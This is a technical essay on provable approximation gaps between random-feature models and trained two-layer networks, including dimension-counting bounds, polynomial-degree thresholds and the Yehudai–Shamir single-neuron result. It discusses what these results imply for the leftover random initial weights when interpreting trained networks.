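# What random features cannot compute: provable gaps to trained networks, and what they imply for leftover random weights

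## Random features, learned features and leftover random weights

A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A random-feature model has the same structure, but its hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the last, linear layer is trained. Since 2019 theorists have proved that some functions require enormous numbers of random features, although a network that trains its hidden weights learns some of the same functions efficiently. These theorems grew out of a debate over why neural networks learn as well as they do. They are also relevant to trained networks, whose weights may still contain their random starting values with the results of training added on top. It is unclear how much computation those leftover values could perform.

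### One network, trained in two ways

Most of the theorems concern a network with a single hidden layer. Theorists call it a two-layer network, because they count the output as a layer. Given an input x, a list of d numbers, it computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to m.

Each term is a neuron. The weight vector wᵢ gives a direction in input space, the bias bᵢ sets the point along that direction at which the neuron switches on, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, max(0, z). The network's width m is its number of neurons. The coefficients aᵢ, together called the readout, combine the neurons' outputs into one number.

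Suppose that training can change only the readout weights aᵢ. The functions σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) are then called random features, because their wᵢ and bᵢ are drawn at random, without knowledge of the target, and stay fixed during training. The output is still nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the aᵢ, so the squared error over the training examples is a convex quadratic in the aᵢ, and ordinary least squares finds its minimum.

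If training also changes the wᵢ and bᵢ, the error surface is no longer a bowl. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. It could get stuck on an irregular surface, but in practice it tends to come close to the lowest possible error. The leading explanation is that a network with more parameters than examples has a perfect fit close to almost any starting point, though Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, describe this as essentially a conjecture. Training these weights is a harder problem, but it can produce learned features, which are neurons whose weights have turned towards the directions on which the target depends.

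### Random wiring and kernel machines

The idea is nearly as old as neural networks. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a hypothetical nervous system in which light-sensitive points on a "retina" feed association units through random connections. An association unit fires when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory impulses reaches a threshold. Learning leaves the connections fixed and changes only each unit's "value", which is how strongly its output counts towards a response. Rosenblatt chose random connections because he assumed that the most important networks in a newborn's brain are largely random, with few genetic constraints.

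*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) used a similar construction to speed up kernel machines. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity between two inputs as their inner product after a fixed map has sent both into a larger space. A kernel machine predicts by adding up the similarities between a new input and the training examples, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Training uses the similarities between all pairs of examples, which could take days with half a million examples. Rahimi and Recht replaced the larger space with D random functions z₁, …, z_D, chosen so that the average of zᵢ(x)zᵢ(y) is close to k(x, y). For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), each function is √2 cos(ω·x + b), with the vector ω drawn from a normal distribution and the phase b drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. This is a neuron with a cosine in place of the ReLU. On a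 bounded set of inputs, approximating the kernel to within ε for every pair at once takes on the order of d/ε² features, up to a logarithmic factor. A linear fit over these features then approximates the kernel machine.

On a forest-cover data set of 522,000 examples, an exact kernel machine took 44 hours to train and misclassified 2.2% of test cases. Least squares over random features built from randomly shifted grids reached the same error rate in 25 minutes, while cosine features misclassified 11.6%. Rahimi and Recht attribute the difference to the grids, which preserve information about which inputs lie near each other. The distribution of the random features therefore matters a great deal, and the model's designer must choose it before seeing the target.

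Random ReLU neurons have a kernel too. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives its formula for neurons without biases whose weights are equally likely to point in any direction. For two inputs, the kernel depends only on their lengths and the angle φ between them, and for fixed lengths it is proportional to (π − φ)cos φ + sin φ. Adding neurons brings the model closer to this kernel, which treats every direction in the input space alike and so offers no special advantage for a target that depends on a single direction.

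### Very wide networks and the lazy regime

Training every weight does not guarantee learned features. In a very wide network each neuron supplies only a small part of the output, so a tiny change in each can add up to the whole change that training requires. If wᵢ moves by a small amount δᵢ, the neuron's output becomes approximately

σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + (δᵢ·x) σ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The unknown δᵢ now enters linearly, and everything that multiplies it dates from the random start. The lazy regime is training in which this approximation holds to the end. As Misiakiewicz and Montanari set it out, a lazy two-layer network is a linear model over two groups of fixed functions: the m neurons themselves, and a further m·d "tangent" features, one for each hidden weight. The second group makes it richer than a model that trains only the readout, but both groups are functions that the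 random draw fixed in advance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a circularity that proofs of laziness have to resolve. The training error shrinks exponentially as long as the features stay nearly constant, and the features stay nearly constant because the fast-shrinking error limits how far the weights can travel. The proof assumes stability over some stretch of training, derives a tighter bound on the movement than it assumed, and uses that bound to extend the stretch.

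Width alone does not force this. Chizat and colleagues trace laziness to the scale of the output, and show that essentially any differentiable model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and then passes through a large enough multiplier. For a two-layer network with a multiplier α(m) in front of the sum, and neurons whose initial outputs average to zero, they bound the expected departure from laziness by a constant times

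1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)).

With the common choice α(m) = 1/√m, both terms go to zero as the width grows. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, and the neurons can keep moving however wide the network becomes.

Their experiments suggest that practitioners would not want a lazy network. They trained two-layer networks on data from a "teacher" network of three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the trained neurons lined up with the teacher's. Networks with large initial weights still fitted the training points, but their neurons barely moved and they predicted new points less accurately. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened image network called VGG-11 classified 89.7% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% after lazy training. A separate random-feature method, built for images, reached 84.2%. Fixed features can therefore classify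 photographs fairly well, and the low lazy score is partly due to the particular features that VGG-11 has at its random start.

### Approximation, samples and computation

Whether random features "can compute" a function involves three separate questions, and arguments go wrong when they are confused. The approximation question is whether any choice of the aᵢ brings f close to the target, regardless of data or algorithm. Closeness is usually measured by relative error, the mean squared error divided by the mean square of the target, so always predicting zero scores 1. The sample question is how many examples are needed before a readout fitted to them also predicts well on new inputs. The computation question is how many steps or arithmetic operations the search takes. Zhao similarly divides the classical theory of deep learning into approximation, generalization and optimization.

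Failure of approximation is the most severe kind, because if no readout of the random features fits the target, neither more data nor a faster computer will help. The well-known lower bounds for random features show this kind of failure. For a network that trains its hidden weights, the main question is whether training finds good weights. A network of one neuron can represent a single-neuron target exactly, for example, but gradient descent must still find the right weights from a reasonable number of examples. Showing that training beats random features therefore requires proving both that no readout of the random features can represent the target and that training can find weights that do. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, prove the first result and rely on earlier work for the second.

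A single positive theorem can cover network size, training time and the number of examples. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that a wide enough network learns low-degree polynomials, and their theorem specifies how many neurons and training steps this takes. Each step uses one new example, so the number of steps is also the number of examples.

Even a linear fit can be hard to compute. The lazy VGG-11 network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, although it had far more parameters than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute low training accuracy in lazy networks to poor conditioning, which means the loss is so flat along some directions that gradient descent hardly moves. A low score for a model with fixed features is therefore, by itself, only weak evidence that no good readout exists.

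### What remains of the random start

Stack the weight vectors wᵢ as the rows of a matrix W. If W0 is the matrix at the random start, the trained matrix is

W = W0 + ΔW,

where ΔW is the sum of all the changes that training made. Anyone who has kept W0 can find ΔW by subtraction. The leftover random weights are the W0 that still sits inside W. The hidden layer computes σ(W0x + ΔWx + b), so the two parts add up separately before the nonlinearity and mix inside it.

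Comparing the sizes of the entries in W0 and in the trained change does not reveal which part matters. In a layer with d = 1,000 inputs, a standard choice is to draw each entry of W0 uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, so no entry is larger than about 0.032. If every input entry equals 1, W0 contributes to each neuron a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.58. If training then adds 0.001 to every weight, the change is small beside most entries of W0, but it contributes 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 to each neuron because the additions all have the same sign. The random part is still more than half that size. For longer inputs of all 1s, the random part stays at about 0.58, while the effect of adding 0.001 to every weight grows in proportion to d and reaches 4 at d = 4,000.

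In the lazy regime, W0 clearly contributes to what the trained network computes. Yehudai and Shamir describe a family of proofs that limit the learning rate and the number of steps so that, at some point in training, the trained readout gives almost the same output whether the hidden matrix is W or W0. W0 then supplies the hidden layer to within a small error, and ΔW is nearly irrelevant. Another family covers networks with a fixed readout, where only the hidden weights are trained. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and these proofs keep training short enough that few neurons switch between these two states on the data. ΔW then contains everything the network has learned, while W0 still determines which neurons are on for which inputs.

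This matters to anyone trying to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. Training produced ΔW in response to data, so there is reason to look for structure in it. W0 was drawn at random before the network had seen any data. If W0 contributes only noise, they can explain ΔW alone and check that the noise is tolerable. If later layers rely on features that W0 happens to provide, an account of ΔW alone omits part of the mechanism. Inspecting W0 by itself will not reveal the missing part, because any usefulness lies in how the trained weights use particular random values. A limit on what W0 could compute would also limit how much an account of ΔW can miss.

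### Three views of random weights

One view is that random features are too weak to matter, because approximating even a single ReLU neuron can require either the number of features or the size of the readout weights to grow exponentially with the input dimension. On this view, no layer of realistic width could extract much from W0, so someone interpreting the weights may treat W0 as noise.

Another is that random features suffice for many ordinary functions, such as smooth functions, low-degree polynomials, and functions of inputs that vary appreciably in only a few directions. W0 could then contribute substantially to what a network ordinarily computes without contradicting any lower bound.

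One can also accept both sets of theorems and think that random weights become powerful when trained parts surround them. A random-feature model passes raw inputs through random weights and applies one linear layer to the result, whereas trained layers in a deep network can control what enters the random weights W0 and process what leaves them.

The views differ on how much a network gains from training its hidden weights, and on how many examples and how much computation that gain requires. They also differ over the distribution of inputs, because theorists have proved the gaps for particular distributions, often a standard Gaussian, and the gaps may be smaller or larger on real data. Finally, they differ on whether theorems about a fixed random layer under a linear readout apply at all to W0 inside a trained model, where ΔW shares the same neurons and every other layer could adapt to W0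 throughout training.

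## The view that random features are too weak: counting dimensions and polynomial degree

People who think random features are too weak often start from the intuition that a readout can use only what the random draw happens to contain. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to image recognition. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) and the Gaussian process (GP) are two descriptions of very wide networks whose hidden neurons hardly change in training. In such a network, a neuron that detects cars "would need to be there at initialization", which the post's author considers "extremely unlikely for functions of any complexity". The author adds that training on one task can then help little with the next, because the features stay the same.

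In the comments, johnswentworth objected that the features researchers find in trained networks are often linear combinations of many neurons' outputs, so no single neuron has to be the detector. The author conceded that some combinations change appreciably in a lazy network, but expected almost all to stay as they were. The author also cited a comparison of finite networks with their lazy counterparts, in which ordinary training was more accurate by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on the CIFAR photographs and 18% on part of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection.

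The objection is even stronger for a random-feature model, because its readout is itself a linear combination. No single random neuron needs to be a car detector if some combination of them comes close to one. The small chance of drawing a detector is therefore weak evidence that the model can't approximate one. The more important question is how many different functions the combinations of a given number of features can approximate, and linear algebra limits that number.

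### How many targets a set of features can cover

For inputs x drawn from a fixed distribution, the inner product ⟨f, g⟩ of two functions is the average of f(x)g(x), and the squared length of f is its mean square, ⟨f, f⟩. The targets φ₁, …, φ_N are orthonormal, meaning that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two different targets averages to zero. Because each target has mean square 1, squared error equals relative error.

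Now draw r random features. In a two-layer network r is the width. Every readout produces a linear combination of the features, so everything the model can output lies in a space of at most r dimensions. Choose orthonormal functions u₁, …, u_k that span this space, with k no larger than r. The best approximation to φᵢ is its perpendicular projection onto the space, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error left over is

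errorᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ ⟨uⱼ, φᵢ⟩².

Averaging over the N targets, and summing over the targets before the basis functions, gives

average error = 1 − (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ ⟨uⱼ, φᵢ⟩².

For a fixed j, the inner sum adds up the squared components of one function, uⱼ, along N perpendicular directions. Together they cannot exceed the squared length of uⱼ, which is 1. There are at most r such sums, so

average error ≥ 1 − r/N.

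With 10,000 features and a million orthonormal targets, the average error is at least 0.99. The reductions in error, summed over all the targets, can total at most 10,000, the number of features. A target needs a reduction of at least 1/2 to reach an error of 1/2 or less, so at most 20,000 of the million targets can do so.

The derivation applies to any features that are fixed before the target is known. The features need not be random, or even be neurons, and the readout weights can be any size.

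Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, bases his version on a lemma that Barron used in 1993 to bound the Kolmogorov width of a class of functions. This width is the error that the best space of a given dimension leaves on the worst member of the class. Hsu does not know where the argument began, but he lists later papers that use it for kernels, parities and random ReLU neurons. In his version the targets need only be nearly orthogonal, and the bound becomes 1 − r(1 + κ)/N, where κ is the square root of the sum of ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩² over all pairs with i ≠ j.

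The same counting argument limits kernel machines, with training examples in place of features, because a kernel machine combines one similarity function per example. Reaching an average error of ε over N orthonormal targets therefore requires at least (1 − ε)N examples. Hsu points out that this holds even if the learner chooses the inputs, as long as it chooses them all before seeing any answers.

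### Parities of k bits

Parities are a convenient family of orthonormal targets. Let the input be d independent bits, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. The parity of any k of them is their product, which is 1 if an even number of them equal −1 and is −1 otherwise. Its square is always 1. Multiplying the parities of two different sets cancels the shared bits, because each squares to 1, and leaves the product of the bits in exactly one set. That product is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so it averages zero.

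There are C(d, k) parities of k bits, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of d. Reaching an average squared error of ε over all of them takes at least (1 − ε)·C(d, k) features. With d = 100, C(d, k) is 4,950 for k = 2, 161,700 for k = 3, about 75 million for k = 5 and about 17 trillion for k = 10. If the target may be the parity of any set of bits, there are 2^d possible targets, or about 10³⁰.

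A network needs very few neurons to compute any one of these parities if its hidden weights can be chosen for that parity. The parity of k bits depends only on their sum, which takes k + 1 values, and k + 1 ReLU neurons that take this sum as input can form a piecewise linear function with the correct output at each value. But finding such weights from examples can take a lot of computation, so the parity example establishes a gap only in approximation.

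Hsu also describes a case in which the obstacle is clearly the fixed features, not the difficulty of the task. If the learner can choose its inputs in advance, known algorithms learn any parity with a number of examples and steps that grows polynomially in d, even when some of the answers are wrong. A kernel machine that can choose its inputs in the same way still needs about 2^d examples.

### Squared error and classification

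All these bounds concern squared error. In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) prove strong lower bounds of this kind for randomly drawn features. They note that if the same technique could give an equally strong bound on the share of inputs a model misclassifies, it would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

The two measures can differ a great deal. Suppose the target is always −1 or 1, and a model's output always has the right sign but has size 1,000 on 1% of inputs and size 1 on the rest. The model classifies every input correctly, but its relative error is about 0.99 even after the best possible rescaling. The counting argument rules out accurate values, but not a good classifier that uses only the sign of the readout. A later layer with a threshold could compute that sign.

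Kamath and colleagues also show that a lower bound on dimension complexity is not a lower bound on the number of random features needed, so older results on exact representation can make random features look weaker than they are. Dimension complexity is the smallest number of fixed features over which a linear classifier can represent every function in a class exactly, whereas random features only have to be approximately right. For inputs of d bits, Kamath and colleagues give a class whose dimension complexity is at least 2 to a power of order d^(1/4), yet on the order of d⁴/ε random features are enough to approximate each function in the class with an expected error rate of at most ε.

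### From most targets to a particular target

An average over targets allows exceptions. Most parities of three bits may be hard for a given draw of features, but the parity of the first three bits could be easy. Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, solve this problem with a symmetry argument inspired by one from Yehudai and Shamir.

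Suppose that shuffling the coordinates changes neither the distribution of the inputs nor the distribution of the features. Some shuffle turns the parity of the first three bits into the parity of any other three. Applying the same shuffle to the features leaves the error unchanged, and the shuffled features are as likely as the original ones. The expected error over random draws of the features is therefore the same for every parity of three bits. These expected errors average at least 1 − r/N, so each is at least 1 − r/N.

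A bound on the expected error also limits how often a random draw of features does much better than average. If r is at most N/4, the features capture on average at most a quarter of the target's mean square. So at most a third of draws capture more than three quarters of it, since otherwise the average would exceed a quarter.

Hsu and colleagues apply this reasoning to random ReLU neurons with inputs drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. Their target is sin(π(x₁ + … + x_k)). Sines of this form for different sets of k coordinates are orthogonal, and shuffling the coordinates turns any one of them into any other. To have an even chance of a relative error of 1/16 or less, a network needs at least C(d, k)/4 random neurons, which is more than 4 trillion for k = 10 and d = 100. The result holds for any distribution of weights and biases that treats the coordinates alike, and for readout weights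 of any size.

A designer who knows which ten coordinates matter can do better by breaking the symmetry and drawing weights that favour those coordinates. The count then no longer applies, because it assumes symmetry.

### Linear targets

Yehudai and Shamir start with a simple case in which the features and the target are both linear. The features are wᵢ·x, where each wᵢ is equally likely to point in any direction, and the target is w*·x for some vector w* of length 1. They prove that if r is at most d/2, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−cd) for some constant c > 0, every readout has squared error at least 1/4.

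Their inputs are standard Gaussian, so the mean square of v·x is the squared length of v, and the error is the squared distance from w* to the space that the wᵢ span. Since the wᵢ are equally likely to point in any direction, we can instead hold that space fixed and treat w* as a random direction. On average, a fraction 1 − r/d of the squared length of w* lies outside the space, which agrees with the counting bound when the N = d targets are the coordinates x₁, …, x_d. For r up to d/2 this average is at least 1/2, and in high dimensions the fraction is very unlikely to fall more than 1/4 below its average, which gives the bound of 1/4.

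Random features have only a mild disadvantage when the target is linear. With r = d random linear features the error is zero, because d random vectors almost surely span the whole space. A single trained neuron can also fit the target, but it has d weights to train, as many as the readout of d random features. Nonlinear targets require many more random features, because there are far more independent functions of each higher degree.

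### Thresholds in polynomial degree

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) work out this requirement for nonlinear neurons in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and the weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere. They assume unlimited data, so any error is approximation error.

Any target f splits into two perpendicular parts, f = f≤ℓ + f>ℓ, where f≤ℓ is the best approximation to f by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. Suppose that the width r lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and stays clear of both ends by a factor d^δ for some fixed δ > 0. Then, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, the best readout has

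squared error ≈ mean square of f>ℓ,

and the discrepancy is a vanishing fraction of the target's mean square. The random features fit the part of degree at most ℓ almost perfectly and capture essentially nothing of the rest.

The negative half of this theorem, that the features miss f>ℓ, holds for practically any nonlinearity σ, but the positive half requires σ to have a component of every degree up to ℓ. For instance, a network of purely quadratic neurons cannot produce a cubic at any width.

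The thresholds follow from counting dimensions. There are on the order of d^(ℓ+1) independent polynomials of degree ℓ + 1, and the distribution of the random weights is the same in every direction of input space. The argument that used shuffles for parities therefore works here with rotations, and it shows that r features capture at most a fraction of order r/d^(ℓ+1) of any target purely of that degree. Plotted against log r / log d, the error forms a staircase. It is flat between whole numbers, and near each whole number it drops by the mean square of the part of f that has that degree.

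The theorem applies to each target separately, unlike most earlier results. Classical approximation theory bounds the error for the worst function in a smoothness class, with constants that depend on d in an unspecified way. Ghorbani and colleagues remark that such bounds imply little when the number of neurons and d are both large, for example with a million neurons at d = 100.

### One more degree from lazy training

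Ghorbani and colleagues also analyse the tangent features of a lazy network by themselves, as the neural tangent model. They show that at widths between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) this model fits the part of the target of degree at most ℓ + 1, one degree more than the random neurons can fit.

The gain comes from having more coefficients to fit. A network of width r has r readout weights but r·d tangent features. When the two models have the same number of trainable parameters, their thresholds are the same. The tangent model then needs less computation, because a prediction takes about as many operations as the model has parameters, whereas the random-feature model needs about d times as many.

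Extra layers do not remove the thresholds as long as training stays lazy. An infinitely wide, fully connected lazy network of any depth is a kernel machine, and if its starting weights are Gaussian, its kernel treats all directions alike. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that such a machine is formally a random-feature model with the training inputs as its weight vectors, so their theorem applies with the number of examples n in place of the width. None of these networks can do better than predicting zero on the target x₁³ − 3x₁ until n approaches d³, which is a million examples at d = 100, even though the target depends on only one coordinate.

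### Experiments with a quadratic and a cubic

Ghorbani and colleagues tested random features on a simple quadratic, the sum of the squares of the first half of the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the second half. This function has no linear part, so the theorem predicts that random features will do no better than the trivial predictor until r approaches d². They generated data with d = 20, 30, 50 and 100 and used shifted ReLU neurons, max(w·x − 0.5, 0). They fitted the readout by least squares, measured its error on 1,500 new inputs and averaged over ten repetitions. The random-feature model did not beat the trivial predictor at any of the four values of d.

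The neural tangent model, tested at d = 30 and d = 50, did learn the quadratic, and its error appeared to fall towards zero as the number of examples grew. It failed on a cubic, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. Both outcomes match the predicted gain of one degree. The runs used limited data, so a shortage of examples alone could explain a high error. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it rules out that explanation in high dimensions for widths well below the threshold.

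For the cubic, the experimenters also tried pointing each weight vector along a randomly chosen coordinate axis and giving it a random length. This suits the target, which is a sum of functions of single coordinates. With these hidden weights fixed and only the readout fitted, the error was significantly below the trivial level. However, the experimenters used their knowledge of the target to choose the distribution, so these do not count as random features. The test shows only that a network can represent the cubic with suitable hidden weights.

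Without the shift of 0.5, random ReLU neurons could fit almost none of the cubic xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ at any width. A ReLU without a shift is max(u, 0) = u/2 + |u|/2, a linear function plus an even function, and every combination of such neurons has the same form. The cubic is odd, and on a high-dimensional sphere it is almost uncorrelated with every linear function. The same limit applies to every odd degree from three up, but neurons without a shift can fit quadratics. Almost any nonzero shift removes the limit.

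### What the thresholds mean at realistic widths

The number of monomials of degree at most ℓ in d variables is C(d + ℓ, ℓ). At d = 100 this gives 101 monomials for ℓ = 1, 5,151 for ℓ = 2 and 176,851 for ℓ = 3. On the sphere, the squares of the coordinates always add up to d, but this makes only 1 of the 5,151 and 101 of the 176,851 redundant. Fitting every polynomial of degree at most ℓ takes at least one feature for each remaining monomial.

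At d = 100, a layer of 10,000 random neurons has about twice as many features as there are monomials up to degree 2, so the count does not rule out fitting quadratics. But the layer captures on average at most 6% of a purely cubic target. At d = 1,000, there are 501,501 monomials up to degree 2 and about 168 million up to degree 3, and the same layer captures on average at most 2% of even a purely quadratic target.

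Each additional degree multiplies the required number of features by a factor of order d, so the number grows exponentially with the degree but only polynomially with d at a fixed degree. Doubling the dimension multiplies the number by about four for quadratics and about eight for cubics. The number becomes exponential in d only when the target needs a degree that grows with d. Examples include the parity of half the bits and the single ReLU neuron with large weights for which Yehudai and Shamir prove their exponential bound.

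These figures support the view that leftover random weights are too weak if the function is at least quadratic and the layer's inputs spread evenly over a thousand directions. They support it much less if the function is linear. The even spread matters because Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that when inputs lie close to a subspace of d₁ dimensions, the relevant dimension may be d₁ rather than d.

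## The sharpest case for weakness: a single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir's exponential bound applies to a single ReLU neuron, a much simpler target than a high-degree parity. It is the most quotable result in favour of treating leftover random weights as noise, but how strongly it supports that view depends on how accurately random features must approximate the neuron.

### Two theorems about one neuron

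The inputs x are standard Gaussian, so their d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is max(0, w*·x + b*), where the weight vector w* has length d³ and the bias b* is at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size. (The paper's introduction gives the length as d², but both theorems use d³.) A model with features f₁, …, f_r and readout weights a₁, …, a_r outputs N(x) = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ(x). With high probability over the draw of the features, any readout with squared error at most 1/50 has

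r · maxᵢ|aᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d) / (200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. The number of features and the largest readout weight can share the burden, but their product has to be exponential.

Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 of the paper reach this conclusion for different kinds of features. In Theorem 4.1 every feature has the form fᵢ(Wx). The matrix W can have any number of rows, each a unit vector in a uniformly random direction, and the fᵢ can be almost any functions that do not depend on the draw of W. An ordinary random neuron has this form, because fᵢ can select one row's output and apply a ReLU to it. So does a random network of any depth whose first layer multiplies the input by W. For these features the conclusion holds whatever the direction of w*.

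Theorem 4.2 drops the projection and allows any distribution over sets of r functions. It therefore covers deep networks with any random start, the similarity functions of a kernel machine and the tangent features of a lazy ReLU network. But it guarantees only that some direction w* is hard. No theorem this general could prove every direction hard, because a designer could include the neuron for one chosen direction among the features.

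Both theorems also require d to exceed some constant, and they cap the root mean square of each feature at exp(c′d) for another constant c′. Without a cap, one could get around the condition on readout weights by scaling up the features. Theorem 4.2 holds with probability at least 1 − r·exp(−cd). The statement of Theorem 4.1 omits the factor r, but its proof gives the same probability.

### A wave made of ReLU neurons

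The proof begins with a small network that random features cannot approximate at all, and turns to the single neuron later. Let K = 6d² + 1 and define a function of one variable,

ψ(z) = max(0, z + K) − 1 + 2 Σₙ (−1)ⁿ max(0, z + K − 2n), with n running from 1 to K.

The first neuron switches on at z = −K, and ψ starts to rise from −1 with slope 1. When ψ reaches 1, two units later, the next neuron switches on with coefficient −2 and changes the slope to −1. Each later neuron reverses the slope again, so ψ zigzags between −1 and 1 from −K to K, repeating every four units. Building ψ takes K + 1 neurons, or 60,002 at d = 100.

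For a weight vector w of norm d, z = w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation d. At d = 100, about a hundred periods of the zigzag fit within two standard deviations of zero. The ends of the zigzag lie 6d standard deviations out, so z practically never reaches them. Yehudai and Shamir's proof uses only the fact that ψ(w·x) has mean square at least 1/6. The actual value is close to 1/3, the average of the squared zigzag over a full period.

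### Why fixed features miss the wave

Yehudai and Shamir show that, for any fixed function f, the squared inner product of f with ψ(w·x), averaged over random directions of w, is at most 20‖f‖²·exp(−cd), where ‖f‖² is the mean square of f. They rely on a lemma from Shamir's earlier work on neural networks that are hard to learn, so whether gradient descent could find ψ is a separate question.

The inner product is so small because waves in different directions are nearly uncorrelated. The main component of ψ(w·x) is the sine wave sin(πw·x/2). For Gaussian inputs, two such waves whose weight vectors have length d and meet at a small angle θ, in radians, have a correlation of about

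exp(−(πdθ/2)²/2).

At d = 100, this is about 0.02 for an angle of one degree and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for two degrees. A 100-dimensional space can hold more than 10¹⁴⁰ directions, all at least two degrees apart. As in the counting argument, f's limited mean square is split among all these nearly perpendicular waves, so f can correlate only weakly with most of them.

Averaging over the random draw of the features as well shows that, for some direction w*, a typical feature is almost uncorrelated with the wave ψ(w*·x). Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average, so any one feature rarely has an inner product above exp(−cd) with this wave. Adding up the chance of a larger inner product over all r features shows that, with probability at least 1 − r·exp(−cd), none of them exceeds this bound. The constant c shrinks a little at these steps, partly to absorb the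 size of the features.

For any readout N, expanding the square gives

‖N − ψ‖² = ‖ψ‖² − 2⟨N, ψ⟩ + ‖N‖².

The last term cannot be negative, and each feature contributes at most maxᵢ|aᵢ|·exp(−cd) to the inner product, so

‖N − ψ‖² ≥ ‖ψ‖² − 2r · maxᵢ|aᵢ| · exp(−cd).

Unless r·maxᵢ|aᵢ| is exponentially large, the subtracted term is negligible and the readout does no better on ψ than predicting zero.

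### From the wave to one of its neurons

The wave ψ(w*·x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of neurons that share the weight vector w* and differ only in their biases. Suppose each of these neurons could be approximated by some readout of the random features with a root mean square error of at most δ. Combining these approximations with the coefficients of ψ would then approximate ψ. The absolute values of those coefficients add up to 1 + 2K, or about 12d², so the error would be at most about 12d²δ.

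But no readout with moderate weights comes within √(1/6), or about 0.41, of ψ, so δ must be at least about 0.034/d² for at least one of the neurons. The argument doesn't show which one, only that its weight vector has length d and its bias is at most K in absolute value.

Yehudai and Shamir multiply everything by d² to turn 0.034/d² into a constant. For any positive λ, max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z), so the scaled function is still a ReLU neuron. Its weight vector has length d³, its bias is of order d⁴ at most, and no moderate readout can get the error below 0.034. The printed proof mixes squared and unsquared errors around this step. Separating them gives a squared error of roughly 1/1,000 instead of the 1/50 in the theorems, but the dependence on d stays the same.

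The proof so far establishes only one hard direction, w*, which is all that Theorem 4.2 states. For features of the form fᵢ(Wx), the symmetry argument used for parities extends the result to every direction, with rotations in place of shuffles. A rotation can take w* to any other vector of the same length without changing the distribution of the Gaussian inputs or of the rows of W. A draw of W that permits a good readout is therefore equally improbable for both neurons.

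### The same neuron at unit length

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by d³ only multiplies its output by d³. The theorems keep the permitted squared error at 1/50 while the target's mean square grows like d⁶, so the permitted error as a fraction of that mean square shrinks like 1/d⁶, a far stricter requirement than 1/50.

Dividing the target and the readout weights by d³ shows how accurate. The weight vector then has length 1, the bias is at most about 6d, and the squared error that the theorems rule out is

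1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100.

The root mean square error is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. A unit-length neuron without a bias has mean square 1/2, so the relative squared error is 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Yehudai and Shamir remark that their proof also works for shorter weight vectors if the permitted error shrinks accordingly.

The theorems therefore rule out only extremely accurate copies of a neuron. At d = 100, a modest number of random features with modest readout weights could reproduce the neuron to within one part in a million without contradicting either theorem. Many networks run in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds each number to about one part in 2,000 at best, so they could not make use of the accuracy that the theorems rule out. Rough copies are possible with relatively few random features. Polynomials of degree 2 capture about 98% of the mean square of a neuron without a bias, so the degree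 thresholds of Ghorbani and colleagues imply that a layer somewhat wider than d² can copy it with a relative error of about 2%.

The result that random features fail at a constant relative error applies to ψ, which is a network, not a single neuron. The network need not be large, because at d = 100 only about 500 of its 60,002 neurons switch on within five standard deviations of zero, and the others hardly affect its shape on typical inputs. But ψ rises and falls about a hundred times across the usual range of w·x, whereas a single neuron bends once.

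The single-neuron theorems therefore give little reason to treat the leftover random weights W0 as noise. If a later layer would benefit from a neuron that training has not built, and a 1% error is acceptable, the theorems do not rule out approximating that neuron with a combination of random ones. They are relevant to W0 mainly if the missing function oscillates rapidly along a direction that the random draw did not favour.

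### Large readout weights

The other qualification is that the bound on r·maxᵢ|aᵢ| does not rule out reproducing a neuron from a moderate number of features with very large readout weights. When large weights have opposite signs, the features can mostly cancel and leave a function that none of them resembles. For example, with readout weights of 1,000 and −1,000, the ReLU neurons max(0, z + 0.001) and max(0, z) sum to 0 below z = −0.001 and to 1 above z = 0, which is nearly a step function.

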